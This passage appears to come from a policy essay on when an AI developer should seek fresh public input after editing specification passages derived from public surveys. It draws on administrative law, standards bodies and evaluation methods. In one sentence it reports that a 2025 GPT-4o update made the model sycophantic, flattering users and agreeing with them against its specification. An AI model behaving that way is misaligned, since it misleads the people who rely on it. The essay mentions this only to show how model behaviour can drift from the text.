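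With three options, the result can depend on how the developer counts. Suppose 40% of people most want the model to say plainly that a claim is false, 35% want it to set out the evidence, and 25% want a correction only when the user asks for one. Plain correction has the most first choices, but if everyone in the last group would rather have the evidence than plain correction, then 60% prefer the evidence to plain correction. A developer with full rankings, like those from OpenAI's survey, could compare the old behaviour with the new one directly. It should choose this method before it sees the results.

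A clear overall majority can also hide a minority with far more at stake, such as people who have the illness that the false claim is about. In a survey across many countries, an overall 70% for A may include places where most people chose B. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides that no single default can satisfy, and it has raised the possibility of several defaults. In such cases, letting users choose between A and B might fit the answers better than imposing either rule on everyone, even though it partly reverses the result.

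A second difficulty is that people may have answered without thinking about the costs. After OpenAI's survey, the company's reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh. For example, they asked whether permissive rules could enable mass manipulation and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. A developer could reasonably say that people would have preferred B if they had known about these problems.

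The developer can test that prediction. It could take 400 new people at random, ask half of them the original question, and give the other half the same question with a short account of the drawbacks of both options. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second choose A, the developer has good evidence that the old majority depended on missing information. If the second figure is 65%, it doesn't, because a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance. An outsider should check the account of the drawbacks, since alarming wording could itself turn people against an option.

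The hardest case is one where A turns out to cause harm. Suppose the developer finds that some users, when told flatly that a claim is false, stop asking the model about their illness and follow worse advice elsewhere. The developer shouldn't keep A merely because 70% of people once chose it, and most of them would presumably not want it to. Under the check, the developer could switch to B immediately, but it couldn't say that the public had asked for B, or would have, until someone had shown people the new evidence and asked them. Until then, B would be a company decision, though perhaps a very good one.

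### Whether published reasons are enough

Many lawyers would probably find the contradiction check unnecessary, because an agency doesn't have to win a vote to change its mind. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Wages* that an agency may change course if it does so consciously, believes the new policy is better, and gives good reasons for it. The agency must also consider whether people have seriously relied on the old policy, but the Court has set a high bar for what counts, such as decades of reliance by an industry. On this view, a developer that publishes the vote and explains why it chose B has done everything it should. Outsiders can then criticize the reasons, which is arguably more useful than another survey.

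The answers may also deserve less deference than the word "authority" suggests. Nobody elected the 1,000 participants. The developer chose the prompts, and the participants spent a short time on each one and will not be held responsible for the consequences. A majority can be mistaken about medicine or unfair to a minority. If a developer had to treat the answers as binding, it might stop asking about anything important. OpenAI never promised to follow its survey, and it openly set aside some proposals for reasons of principle or feasibility.

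These are good arguments against making a majority binding, and the check leaves the developer free to adopt B. They do less to justify continuing to credit the public with the passage, because B's 300 votes were not a majority, even if B is the better rule. An agency rarely has this problem, because its rule has the force of law whether or not commenters liked it. A developer that publishes its reasons and drops the credit satisfies both the lawyers' view and the check.

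The remaining disagreement is about a developer that is always willing to stop crediting passages to the public. It could run a popular survey, enjoy the publicity, and relabel the passages a few months later. Neither published reasons nor the check would do much to stop this, but an advance commitment might. The developer could tell participants before they answer whether it will treat a clear majority as advice or as a decision it will depart from only for stated causes, such as evidence of harm. If it promises the second and then merely publishes reasons for preferring something else, participants can fairly complain that it broke its word, much as the e-cigarette makers did when the FDA declined to read the plans it had called critical.

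## Setting a threshold for new notice

A developer that decides edit by edit whether to ask the public again will often be tempted not to. A threshold written in advance would leave it less room to avoid asking. The federal foreseeability test makes a poor threshold, partly because it allows only two outcomes, either no further comment or a whole new proposal. Some states and standards bodies have more detailed rules, and California's is the most useful for an AI developer because it adds a third outcome.

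### California's three tiers

Section 11346.8(c) of the California Government Code covers changes that a state agency makes to a proposed regulation after showing it to the public. As the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?* explains, the agency must put each change into one of three tiers:

- **Nonsubstantial:** the agency need not give any more notice.
- **Substantial but sufficiently related to the proposal:** the agency must take comments on the change for at least 15 days.
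- **Substantial and not sufficiently related:** the agency must publish a new notice and take comments for at least 45 days, as it did for the original proposal.

The California Code of Regulations' *Nonsubstantial Changes* counts a change as nonsubstantial if it clarifies the text "without materially altering the requirements, rights, responsibilities, conditions, or prescriptions" in it. *Sufficiently Related Changes*, in the same code, treats a change as sufficiently related if a reasonable person among those directly affected could have seen from the notice that the change might result.

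That second definition is close to the federal test, but California requires a comment period for every substantial change and uses the definition only to decide how long it must be. In the pseudoscience example, the federal test would let the developer adopt a rule that the model corrects false claims only when the user asks, without another comment period, even though most participants opposed this. California's rule would give people 15 days to object.

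The 15-day round requires fairly little of the agency. It posts the changed text on its website and mails it to everyone who commented in writing, testified at the hearing or asked for updates. It need not hold another hearing, and people may comment only on the changes. The agency must mark these clearly, for example with double underlining, footnotes or annotations, and explain its method on the first page (*Cal. Code Regs. tit. 1 § 46*). It must then respond to the comments in writing. An agency that wants to rely on a document it has not disclosed before must also take comments on that document for 15 days.

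The agency chooses the tier, but the Office of Administrative Law, a separate state body, has 30 working days to check that the agency followed the procedure, and can reject the regulation if it did not. Under California Government Code § 11349.4, the agency can rewrite a rejected regulation and resubmit it within 120 days without new notice, unless it has "significantly changed" the substance.

California also exempts some edits to regulations already in force. The exempt edits listed in the California Water Boards' *CCR Title 1, Section 100 Changes* include correcting grammar or cross-references and renumbering, reordering or relocating a regulation. An AI developer could copy most of this list but should be careful about relocation. When OpenAI moved its principle on side effects from root level to user level, it let users override that principle. Moving a passage should be exempt only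 if the passage keeps the same authority level and exceptions.

### One word in California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency used the 15-day tier in 2025 for a revision that critics considered drastic. It was writing regulations on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decision-making technology (software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire). The agency had first invited comments in February 2023 and held public sessions on draft text in May 2024, according to the timeline in its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*.

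The California Privacy Protection Agency published its formal proposal on 22 November 2024. Because of the Los Angeles wildfires, it extended the comment period to 19 February 2025, 89 days in all. On 4 April the agency's board told staff to scale the draft down, and on 1 May it approved a narrower version for a second round of comment. *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the board deemed the changes "substantial and sufficiently related". The agency's *Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations* (2025) allowed 24 days for comment, from 9 May to 2 June, and asked people to address only the modifications.

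The November draft covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions. In the most important edit, the May draft limited coverage to technology used to "substantially replace" them. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that replacing a human decision means relying on the software's output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A bank whose loan officer relies heavily on a computer's score could easily have been covered by the November draft, but the May draft does not cover it if the officer meets those three conditions.

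The agency also removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions that trigger the rules. It deleted every reference to artificial intelligence, a section on identifying people by physical or biological traits, and a duty to notify people of adverse decisions. Staff estimated that the revision would reduce businesses' direct costs by 64%. But not every change favoured business. The agency removed an exception that had let companies use automated decisions for security and fraud prevention without offering an opt-out, saying the narrower definition had made the exception unnecessary.

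Whether the revision belonged in the 15-day tier is debatable. Businesses were bound to ask for a narrower rule, so anyone reading the November draft could have foreseen some narrowing, but its extent was harder to predict. Jennifer Urban, the board's chair, said that staff had moved further from consumer protection than the board's own guidance in April. The National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) noted that the agency had to finish within a year or start again, which gave it a reason to hurry. However, a 45-day comment period opening on 9 May would have ended on 23 June, only three weeks later than the one it held and well before the November deadline.

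The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons, Appendix B* summarises second-round comments that accused the agency of giving in to industry pressure and asked it to restore the original draft. Some companies wanted the security exception back. The agency rejected both requests, made no further substantive changes and adopted the regulations on 24 July. The Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

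The second round changed nothing of substance, but it was probably more than a formality. The agency had to state publicly that it had narrowed the rules to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time" and explain why it thought the security exception was no longer needed. An agency that expects a second round may also cut less in the first place, though the file doesn't show whether this one did.

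The way the agency sorted its smaller edits is more helpful to an AI developer. It listed added commas, new abbreviations and a corrected typo as non-substantial. It listed some one-word changes, such as "seeks" becoming "plans", as sufficiently related modifications, so it did not treat an edit as trivial because it was short. It used the word "clarify" more loosely. The agency said it had "clarified" that significant decisions do not include advertising, but its stated reason for the change was that it reduced the activities the rules covered. A developer might do the same, but in California the label did no harm because the agency took comments on the change anyway.

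### How different is too different

The 1981 Model State Administrative Procedure Act, a template for state legislatures, has no short comment period. An agency may not adopt a rule "substantially different" from the one it proposed. It has to end the proceeding and begin another, with at least 30 days for comments unless the state chooses a different number. To decide whether a rule is substantially different, one must consider:

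1. how far the people affected should have understood that the proposal would affect their interests;
2. how far the subject matter or issues differ from those of the proposal;
3. how far the effects differ from those the proposal would have had.

A rule that has the model report users who repeat false medical claims would do badly on all three. Someone who cared about privacy but not pseudoscience would have had no reason to answer the survey carefully. A rule that has the model correct false claims only on request does well on the first two and badly on the third. The Act doesn't explain how to weigh one against another, so two careful people could read it and disagree.

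North Carolina has a firmer version. According to the NCDHHS's *Substantial change of rule language*, an agency must publish a substantially different text and take comments on it before adopting it. The statute's three criteria resemble those of the Model Act, but meeting any one of them is enough to make a text substantially different. This is easier to apply than a test that weighs the criteria together, although people can still argue about whether the public "could not reasonably have expected" an effect.

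New York requires a notice of revised rulemaking, with at least 45 days for comments, after a "substantial revision". This is a change that materially alters the purpose, meaning or effect of the proposed text. A change that merely defines or clarifies the text doesn't count. Under the statute, the agency must compare the new text with the version in the most recent notice. It therefore has to count all the changes since that notice together, and cannot stay below the threshold by making them one at a time.

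English courts set a much higher threshold. In *R (Smith) v East Kent Hospital NHS Trust* (2002), a dispute about reorganising hospital services, Mr Justice Silber held that a public body must consult again only if there is "a fundamental difference" between what it consulted on and what it now wants to do. He was balancing a strong duty to consult against the health service's need to make decisions. In *R (Elphinstone) v Westminster City Council* (2008), which concerned replacing a London school with an academy, the High Court explained that a change is fundamental if it would be conspicuously unfair to proceed without consulting again.

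Silber's concern about endless consultation also applies to AI developers, who revise their specifications more often than hospitals close wards. But the English threshold works because a court can enforce it. A developer judging its own edits would rarely call one fundamental or admit to being conspicuously unfair. English law also prescribes no step for changes that are important but not fundamental, and many edits to a specification will fall into that category.

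### Lists and classes from standards bodies

Technical standards are more like AI specifications than regulations are. Private organisations write the standards, and engineers build products to match them. The bodies that publish standards have had to decide which edits need another review, so their rules on this are concrete.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write US technical standards. Its *Essential Requirements* define a substantive change as one that directly and materially affects the use of the standard. Examples include changing "shall" (a requirement) to "should" (a recommendation) or the reverse; adding, deleting or revising requirements, however few; and making compliance with another standard mandatory. A substantive change to a draft needs a new public review of 30 to 60 days, depending on how easily people can get the text.

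Two people checking whether "shall" has become "should" will nearly always agree, but a word list misses many changes. A search for "shall" and "should" would have missed the edit in *Daimler Trucks* from "will be required" to "is required", which changed who qualified for a penalty. The exact ANSI list would also work poorly for the Model Spec, where OpenAI writes much of the text with "should" and uses authority levels to show how firmly each part binds. A developer would need its own list, including changes of authority level, new or deleted exceptions, and shifts between "always" and "usually".

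The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for the web, sorts edits by their effect on software built on the standard. The first two classes in its *Process Document* are editorial. One covers changes that leave the text alone, such as repairing a broken link, and the other covers changes to the text that no reasonable implementer would read as altering the requirements. A third class covers changes that may affect whether software conforms to the standard but add no new features, and a fourth covers new features. A correction that affects conformance generally needs a review of at least 60 days before it becomes part of a finished standard.

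An edit affects conformance if it makes compliant software noncompliant or the reverse, or if it removes an ambiguity so that software whose status was unclear now plainly passes or fails. The W3C doesn't exempt edits that remove an ambiguity, because someone may have built a product on the other reading. Many AI developers would exempt them as clarifications. The W3C also doesn't treat an edit as editorial if people disagree about whether it changes the requirements.

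The W3C's approach fits AI specifications well. One can replace "software" with "a response from the model" and ask whether the edit would change the verdict on any response. Suppose the old text tells the model to correct false medical claims, and the new text adds homeopathy as an example. The edit changes no verdicts if graders using the old text already agreed that endorsing homeopathy was a violation. If they were split, the edit settles their disagreement, and the W3C's approach would count it as substantive.

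The approach is a little too sensitive on its own, because it ignores how important a change is. For example, a rule that corrections go in a separate paragraph changes which responses comply, but hardly anyone would want a survey about it.

### Importance to a reasonable participant

US securities law has a test for whether a fact is important that might fill this gap. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) arose after National Industries bought 34% of TSC's voting shares and the two companies asked shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document sent to shareholders before the vote left out facts about National's control over TSC. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

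The U.S. Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury their shareholders in trivial information. It required that, if a fact was omitted, there be a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would consider it important in deciding how to vote". The fact didn't have to change anyone's vote, but it had to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

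A developer could ask whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable participant would have considered the edit important in deciding how to answer. The threshold would then depend on what concerns people rather than on how many words change. The developer could also compare the edit with the "total mix" of what the specification already says. If one passage already forbids the model to diagnose users, repeating the ban in another adds little, even if the second passage came from the public.

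Courts use "might" when they ask whether missing notice did harm, because by then they know that people had no chance to comment. But a threshold has to sort every edit in advance, and almost any edit might matter to somebody. "Would" is therefore better here, as long as the reasonable participant is someone the edit affects. A rule on how the model discusses insulin may be unimportant to most people but very important to those with diabetes.

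The TSC test would be harder to apply to people surveyed about AI than to shareholders. Judges can tell roughly what shareholders care about because most shareholders want to make money. Survey participants want different things from one another, so staff could disagree about what a reasonable participant would find important, or imagine a participant who agrees with them.

### How the rules compare

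| Rule | What triggers new comment | Who decides | Length | What is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Any substantial change | Agency, then the Office of Administrative Law | At least 15 days if sufficiently related, otherwise 45 | Nonsubstantial changes |
| 1981 Model Act | A substantially different rule | Agency, then courts | At least 30 days in a new proceeding, unless the state sets another figure | Lesser differences |
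| New York | A change that materially alters purpose, meaning or effect | Agency, then courts | At least 45 days | Changes that merely define or clarify |
| English case law | A fundamental difference | Public body, then courts | No fixed period | Anything less than fundamental |
| ANSI | A change that directly and materially affects use | The organisation writing the standard, subject to appeal | 30 to 60 days | Editorial changes |
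| W3C (finished standards) | A change that may affect conformance | Working group, subject to the W3C's approval | At least 60 days | Editorial changes |
| *TSC Industries* | A fact that a reasonable shareholder would consider important | Company, then courts | None, as the duty is to disclose | Trivial facts |

Developers could probably apply the W3C's rule to an AI specification most consistently, because people can test it on particular responses. ANSI's examples are easier to apply but catch fewer of the edits that matter. Developers would apply the English rule least consistently, since its only guide is a sense of fairness. California's definitions are not much more precise than New York's, but a borderline decision matters less in California because an agency that wrongly treats an important change as foreseeable still has to take comments for 15 days.

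### A draft rule for AI specifications

The rule proposed here combines parts of these sources, and no developer, court or standards body has adopted it. It applies to edits to passages that came from organised public input, and to edits elsewhere that change what those passages require or how firmly they bind. For example, a new root-level rule can override a user-level one without changing its text. For every edit, the developer compares the new text with the last version it put to the public, or with the questions it asked if participants never saw a text.

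| Tier | When it applies | What the developer does | Example from the pseudoscience rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new input | The edit changes the verdict on no response and leaves authority levels and exceptions alone, or a reasonable participant would not consider it important | Publishes the edit in a log with a one-line reason | "False" becomes "false or untrue" |
| Short review | The edit is important, participants should have anticipated it, the consultation record is still fresh, and most answers do not oppose it | Publishes the marked text, takes objections for at least 15 days and answers them | The model also corrects false claims that a user quotes from someone else, which participants had discussed |
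| New consultation | The edit is important and fails any condition for a short review | Asks the public again before crediting it with the new text | The model reports users who repeat false medical claims |

Two further provisions would make the rule harder to evade. If staff disagree about an edit's tier, the higher one applies, as at the W3C. Somebody outside the company can also move an edit up a tier, but not down. A developer that refuses to hold a new consultation can still adopt the edit as its own decision, provided it publishes its reasons and stops saying that the passage came from public input.

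The homeopathy example could fall into either of the lower tiers. If the old text clearly covered homeopathy, the developer could add the example without new input. If graders had disagreed about whether it did, the developer would hold a short review, provided that the record supported the developer's reading and was still current. Calling the change a "clarification" does not affect which tier applies.

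The rule is stricter than federal law about foreseeable edits but more lenient about later amendments. Under *Perez*, an agency generally has to repeat notice and comment to amend an existing regulation, whereas a developer with a fresh record that covers the edit would need only a short review. That seems a fair trade-off, given how often OpenAI updates the Model Spec. A 15-day review would fit between releases, while repeated 60-day reviews could overlap with the next round of edits.

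A short review may attract campaigners and companies rather than a cross-section of the public, so the developer risks replacing a representative answer with an unrepresentative one. The comments in California came largely from people with strong views. The developer should therefore use a short review to look for objections it has missed, and never treat it as a vote. If an objection suggests that most people would oppose the edit, the developer should survey a representative sample to check.

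A developer might also try to exempt passages from the rule by crediting fewer of them to the public. It can do this honestly only at the start, before it has benefited from the credit. The adopted text should therefore include the list of publicly derived passages, so that the rule also covers removing a passage from the list.

People will disagree about what counts as "important" and what someone "should have anticipated", so the developer should test the rule on old edits before adopting it. It could give 100 of them to two people working separately. Their raw agreement rate would be misleading because most edits are minor. Suppose each person marks 90 edits as needing no new input and 10 as needing some, and they agree on 88 of the 100. If they had assigned those labels at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on about 82, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's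 kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, would be (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Each person would have judged 10 edits important enough for new input, but only four of those edits would have been the same. A developer with that result should rewrite the definitions, add worked examples and try again with edits neither person has seen. Measuring how an edit changes the model's behaviour could also settle some of the disagreements.

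## Measuring the change in model behaviour

Two people classifying the same edit often disagree because they have different conversations in mind. Giving them the same conversations and asking what the old and new texts each require makes it easier to see where they disagree. OpenAI and several research groups have built most of the tools for this, mainly for other purposes.

Counting changed words is not a reliable way to measure a change in model behaviour, though it would be simpler. The edit in *Daimler Trucks* mattered even though it changed only the tense of a verb. In OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite, moving one principle from root to user level probably mattered more than many of the new paragraphs. Some sentences could be removed without any effect. For example, the Spec advised earlier models to show their work on hard calculations, but OpenAI notes that its models now learn this through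 reinforcement learning.

### Changes that leave the text alone

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter users and agree with them. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' specifications, notes that this violated OpenAI's specification. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted feedback signals in training.

OpenAI treats a mismatch between the model's behaviour and the Spec as a serious bug, which it fixes by adjusting one or the other. Adjusting the Spec is risky if the passage came from the public, because OpenAI could then be rewriting what participants asked for to match an accident in training.

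A developer can also start reading the same words differently, for instance by giving its graders new instructions or replacing the model that does the grading. To tell these causes apart, it has to change one thing at a time:

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The specification's text | Responses and grader | The edit changed what the specification requires |
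| The model | Text and grader | Training changed what the model does |
| The grader or its instructions | Text and responses | The developer now reads the text differently |

### OpenAI's evals and its ranker

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI uses to compare models' compliance with 225 important clauses of its Model Spec. Each prompt is a short conversation with a rubric defining what counts as compliance. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from. To comply, the model must reply with one haiku and nothing else.

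The model under test writes a response, and GPT-5 Thinking grades it from 1 to 7 after reading the Spec, the conversation, the response and the rubric. It grades each response five times, and OpenAI counts a median score of 6 or 7 as compliant. To check the rubrics, the team had people label sample responses as compliant or not, then looked into every case where the grader disagreed with the label.

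GPT-4o followed the Spec on 72% of the prompts and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe warn that some of this gap exists because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models. OpenAI thinks this effect is small. OpenAI could measure it by grading GPT-4o's answers against both an older version of the Spec and the current one. A developer could assess an edit to a specification in the same way.

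To measure the change, the developer would have to remove the rubrics. A rubric written for the old text gives the grader the old answer, so the grader might miss a change obvious to anyone reading the new text. Removing the rubrics has a drawback, though, because Guo and Wolfe found that they make grading more accurate.

OpenAI's 2025 survey used a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, to rank responses. This model is closer to what a developer needs because it can apply any version of the specification. Its agreement with participants averaged roughly 80%, and OpenAI found that disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

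OpenAI also used the Ranker to compare wordings. Another reasoning model proposed changes to the Spec where the Ranker's rankings differed from the participants'. The Ranker then applied each proposed text, and OpenAI selected proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. A developer could use the same method to see whether a later edit moves the text away from what people wanted. If agreement on pseudoscience fell from 80% to 60% under the new text, the edit would probably fail the contradiction check.

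OpenAI had previously trained the Ranker on human preference data, so some of its agreement with participants may come from that training. If so, the Ranker would understate the effect of an edit. An easy check would be to run it with no Spec. If it still agreed with people nearly 80% of the time, we could learn little about the text from its rankings.

### Disagreement over what a text requires

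Both tools depend on a grader's reading of the text, and graders often read the same text differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated over 300,000 scenarios that set two worthwhile values against each other. In one, a user wants a punchy paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers collected responses from twelve models, scored every response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement between the models.

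Five of the twelve models were from OpenAI. All five failed a check against the Model Spec in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If the Spec were clear, one would expect at least one of five quite different responses to comply, so the result suggests problems in the text, although some of the high-disagreement scenarios may just be hard.

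Three models, each given the complete Spec, checked 5,000 responses, and pairs of them agreed 68% to 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In one disputed case, a parent had asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model had written one. The grader o3 found nothing false in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out established theories. Overall, Claude flagged 48% of the responses as problematic and o3 flagged 36%, so a developer could shift its compliance figure by about 12 points by switching graders.

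Most of these disagreements don't seem to be mistakes. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), a hand audit of disputed conversations found that the models typically cited different provisions of the same document. To settle the dispute, a person would first have to decide how suspicious to be of the user. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) likewise treats disagreement between readers as a measure of how much the text leaves open, rather than as proof that one of them is wrong.

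Small rewordings can remove much of this disagreement. He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five models judge real conversations against them (*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then looked for better wordings of five disputed rules, using one model to simulate twelve readers by following twelve approaches to interpretation borrowed from law. Changing "minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" lowered the disagreement score from 0.337 to 0.016, where 0 means all the readers agree.

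Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen rewordings saw no substantial shift in meaning, but one rewording replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a ban on promoting or condoning it. A response that describes torture without comment arguably breaks the old rule and complies with the new one. A developer could honestly call that edit a clarification. A quick reading might not reveal the difference, but grading a few neutral responses under both texts probably would.

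An edit may also affect how models apply passages it doesn't touch. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge 500 conversations against a simplified Model Spec of 57 rules. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the response said to try it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violations when given all 57. With the full set, the models' overall verdicts contradicted their rule-by-rule verdicts in 40% to 80% of conversations, up from roughly 10% to 30% with two rules. Nearly all the shifts were towards leniency.

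Adding ten rules about images could therefore make a grader more lenient about medicine. This matters most if the grader reads the whole specification during training, because the model may then learn the leniency. If the developer trains on one rule at a time, as many methods do, the shift could come from the measurement alone. The grader that checks an edit should read the specification the same way the training grader does.

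### Running both texts over the same scenarios

None of these projects compares two versions of a specification to decide whether to consult the public again. A developer could combine their methods to do so:

1. Before drafting the edit, choose a set of scenarios. It should include prompts that participants answered, a random sample of real conversations, and known hard cases. Label each one by subject and by who is affected.
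2. After drafting the edit, add scenarios designed to separate the old text from the new. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, do something similar when they ask a model to invent cases that comply with one policy and violate another. Report these separately, because they exaggerate how often the edit matters.
3. Collect four varied responses to each scenario, and use the same ones throughout.
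4. Have a grader judge each response as allowed, unclear or forbidden under the old text, then do the same under the new text in a separate session. Don't tell it which text is new. Repeat this five times and take the median.
5. Run the old text again to see how many verdicts change by chance.
6. Repeat the whole exercise with graders from two other companies. Have people check every scenario that changed and a sample of those that didn't.

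A scenario counts as changed if the edit alters the verdict on any of its responses. Testing 300 scenarios takes 54,000 grading calls (300 scenarios × 4 responses × 3 runs × 5 repeats × 3 graders). That is a lot of computation for one edit, but probably less work than running a new survey.

A low overall rate of change can hide a large change in one subject. Suppose a developer edits its specification's passage on false claims and tests the model on 300 scenarios, 20 on each of 15 subjects. The model's behaviour changes in 12 scenarios, or 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. Nine of those 12 are among the 20 scenarios about medical claims, so behaviour changes in 45% of the medical scenarios and only about 1% of the others. The 45% is a rough estimate because it comes from 20 scenarios, but even the low end of its 95% interval, about 26% to 66%, is far above 4%.

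If the second run of the old text gave different results from the first in 10 of the 300 scenarios, most of the 4% could be noise. But noise spread evenly across the scenarios would account for less than one change among the medical scenarios, so the nine changes there would still need an explanation.

The developer should also count changes by affected group. Perhaps 30 of the 300 scenarios, spread over several subjects, involve users who mention a serious illness and so have more to lose than most, and the model's behaviour changes in eight of those, or 27%. If the survey recorded where participants live, the developer could also check whether the edit forbids a response that most participants in one country ranked first. Such differences are likely, since *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found wide variation in preferences among 15,000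 people in five countries. OpenAI's CoVal dataset, which pairs prompts with criteria that participants wrote for judging the responses, could help explain what a group dislikes about an edit.

Counting changed verdicts can miss an edit that settles an ambiguity. Say that six of ten graders think the old text forbids endorsing homeopathy, and all ten think so once the developer adds it as an example. The majority verdict is the same before and after. Dong and colleagues' measure would detect the change. If a share *x* of readers think that a text permits something, its disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split. Here it falls from 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96 to 0. (Their full method also asks each reader whether the text prohibits the case, and averages the two answers.)

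### What the figures leave out

The interval around the 4% covers only random variation in which scenarios were chosen, and only if the developer drew them at random. If staff picked them to cover the specification, the share of conversations affected may be very different from 4%. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking their absolute scores too seriously, because they don't weight prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. Their prompts are also mostly simple, everyday and text-only, so they would be a poor test of an edit about agents or images.

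The choice of graders matters as much. Dong and colleagues say their scores are useful only for comparing texts judged on the same cases by the same raters. They simulate the raters with a language model, and have compared the scores with real people's disagreements in only one domain, university speech policies. Three graders from different companies may still share a blind spot, so people need to check some of the scenarios graded as unchanged.

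Averages are worst at showing rare but serious cases. Suppose one of the 300 scenarios has a user hinting at suicide, and the edit lets the model ignore the hint. That adds only a third of a percentage point to the share of scenarios where behaviour changed, and leaving the scenario out would make the edit look slightly safer. Even if nothing changed in a random sample of 300 conversations, the true rate of change could be as high as 1%, which is many conversations for a popular model. The developer could give serious cases extra weight, but someone would have to decide how many changes in tone equal one missed suicide risk. Listing the serious cases and reading each one seems more sensible.

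### What a count can trigger

One confirmed change in a verdict is enough to show that an edit isn't purely editorial, so under the tiered draft rule the edit could go through without new input only if it was unimportant. Finding no changes should not exempt an edit, because the developer may have tested the wrong scenarios. The developer could also decide in advance that an outside reviewer must look at any edit that changes the verdict in more than 10% of the scenarios for one subject or group, or in any grave case. The 10% is arbitrary, but fixing it beforehand stops staff from choosing a threshold to suit their edit.

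The same limits could apply when the developer retrains a model. If the model's behaviour under a publicly derived passage changes by more than the limit allows while the text stays the same, the developer should correct the model or, if it would rather keep the new behaviour, treat the change as an amendment.

Developers might learn to write edits whose effects a familiar set of scenarios doesn't detect, so an outside body could keep some of the scenarios private and replace them regularly. Nearly every real edit will probably change some behaviour and be flagged, but a flag only means that somebody has to read a few scenarios.

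Reading the changed scenarios requires human judgement, because the count can't show whether a change matters or whether participants should have anticipated it. In the example, eight of the nine medical scenarios the reviewer reads might change only because the model must now put its correction in a separate paragraph. If the ninth changes because the model may now say nothing when a user has replaced insulin with a herbal remedy, that scenario should decide the tier.

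## Choosing the form of a new consultation, acting urgently and repairing an omission

A developer that decides an edit needs new public input must then choose what to ask and whom. A US agency in the same position has three main options. It can publish a supplemental notice, which sets out a changed or better-explained proposal, often on a single issue. It can reopen the comment period on the existing proposal, usually because new evidence has come in. Or it can start again with a new proposal.

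The Department of Transportation advises its staff to consider a supplemental notice when the final rule looks likely to differ materially from the proposal, when they have new information, or when they want to check that they understood the comments. AI developers that infer general rules from people's rankings of individual answers, as OpenAI does, have particular reason to check that they understood those people correctly.

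### A "clarification" that went out twice

A dispute between the FAA and aircraft repair companies shows how an agency can consult again without reopening every issue. Since 1988 the FAA had required drug tests for people who did safety-sensitive work for airlines "directly or by contract". In February 2002 it proposed to add "including by subcontract at any tier" and called this a clarification. Many commenters objected. Until the mid-1990s, some FAA guidance had covered only subcontractors who took responsibility for declaring a part fit to fly, so some firms might have to change their testing programmes.

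In January 2004 the FAA adopted its other changes and held this one back. Four months later it published a supplemental notice with the same wording, an estimate of the economic effects and answers to the earlier comments. The FAA said it was not reopening its other proposals. It adopted the disputed wording in January 2006.

The companies sued, arguing that the word "clarification" had made the notice misleading. In the D.C. Circuit's *Aeronautical Repair Station Association, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2007), Judge Karen Henderson saw some merit in this argument, because the new words looked to her more like "a choice between two conflicting positions" than a clarification. But she upheld them because the FAA had asked for comments twice and the whole industry knew what was at stake.

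If users complain that a sentence about homeopathy, presented as a clarification, changes the rule, an AI developer could likewise release the rest of its update, hold back the disputed sentence and consult on that sentence alone.

### Whom to ask

All three agency procedures invite comments from anyone who cares to reply, so an agency mainly chooses what to ask about. A developer can also choose its respondents. The match between the two sets of options is therefore loose, and the costs and times below are rough estimates:

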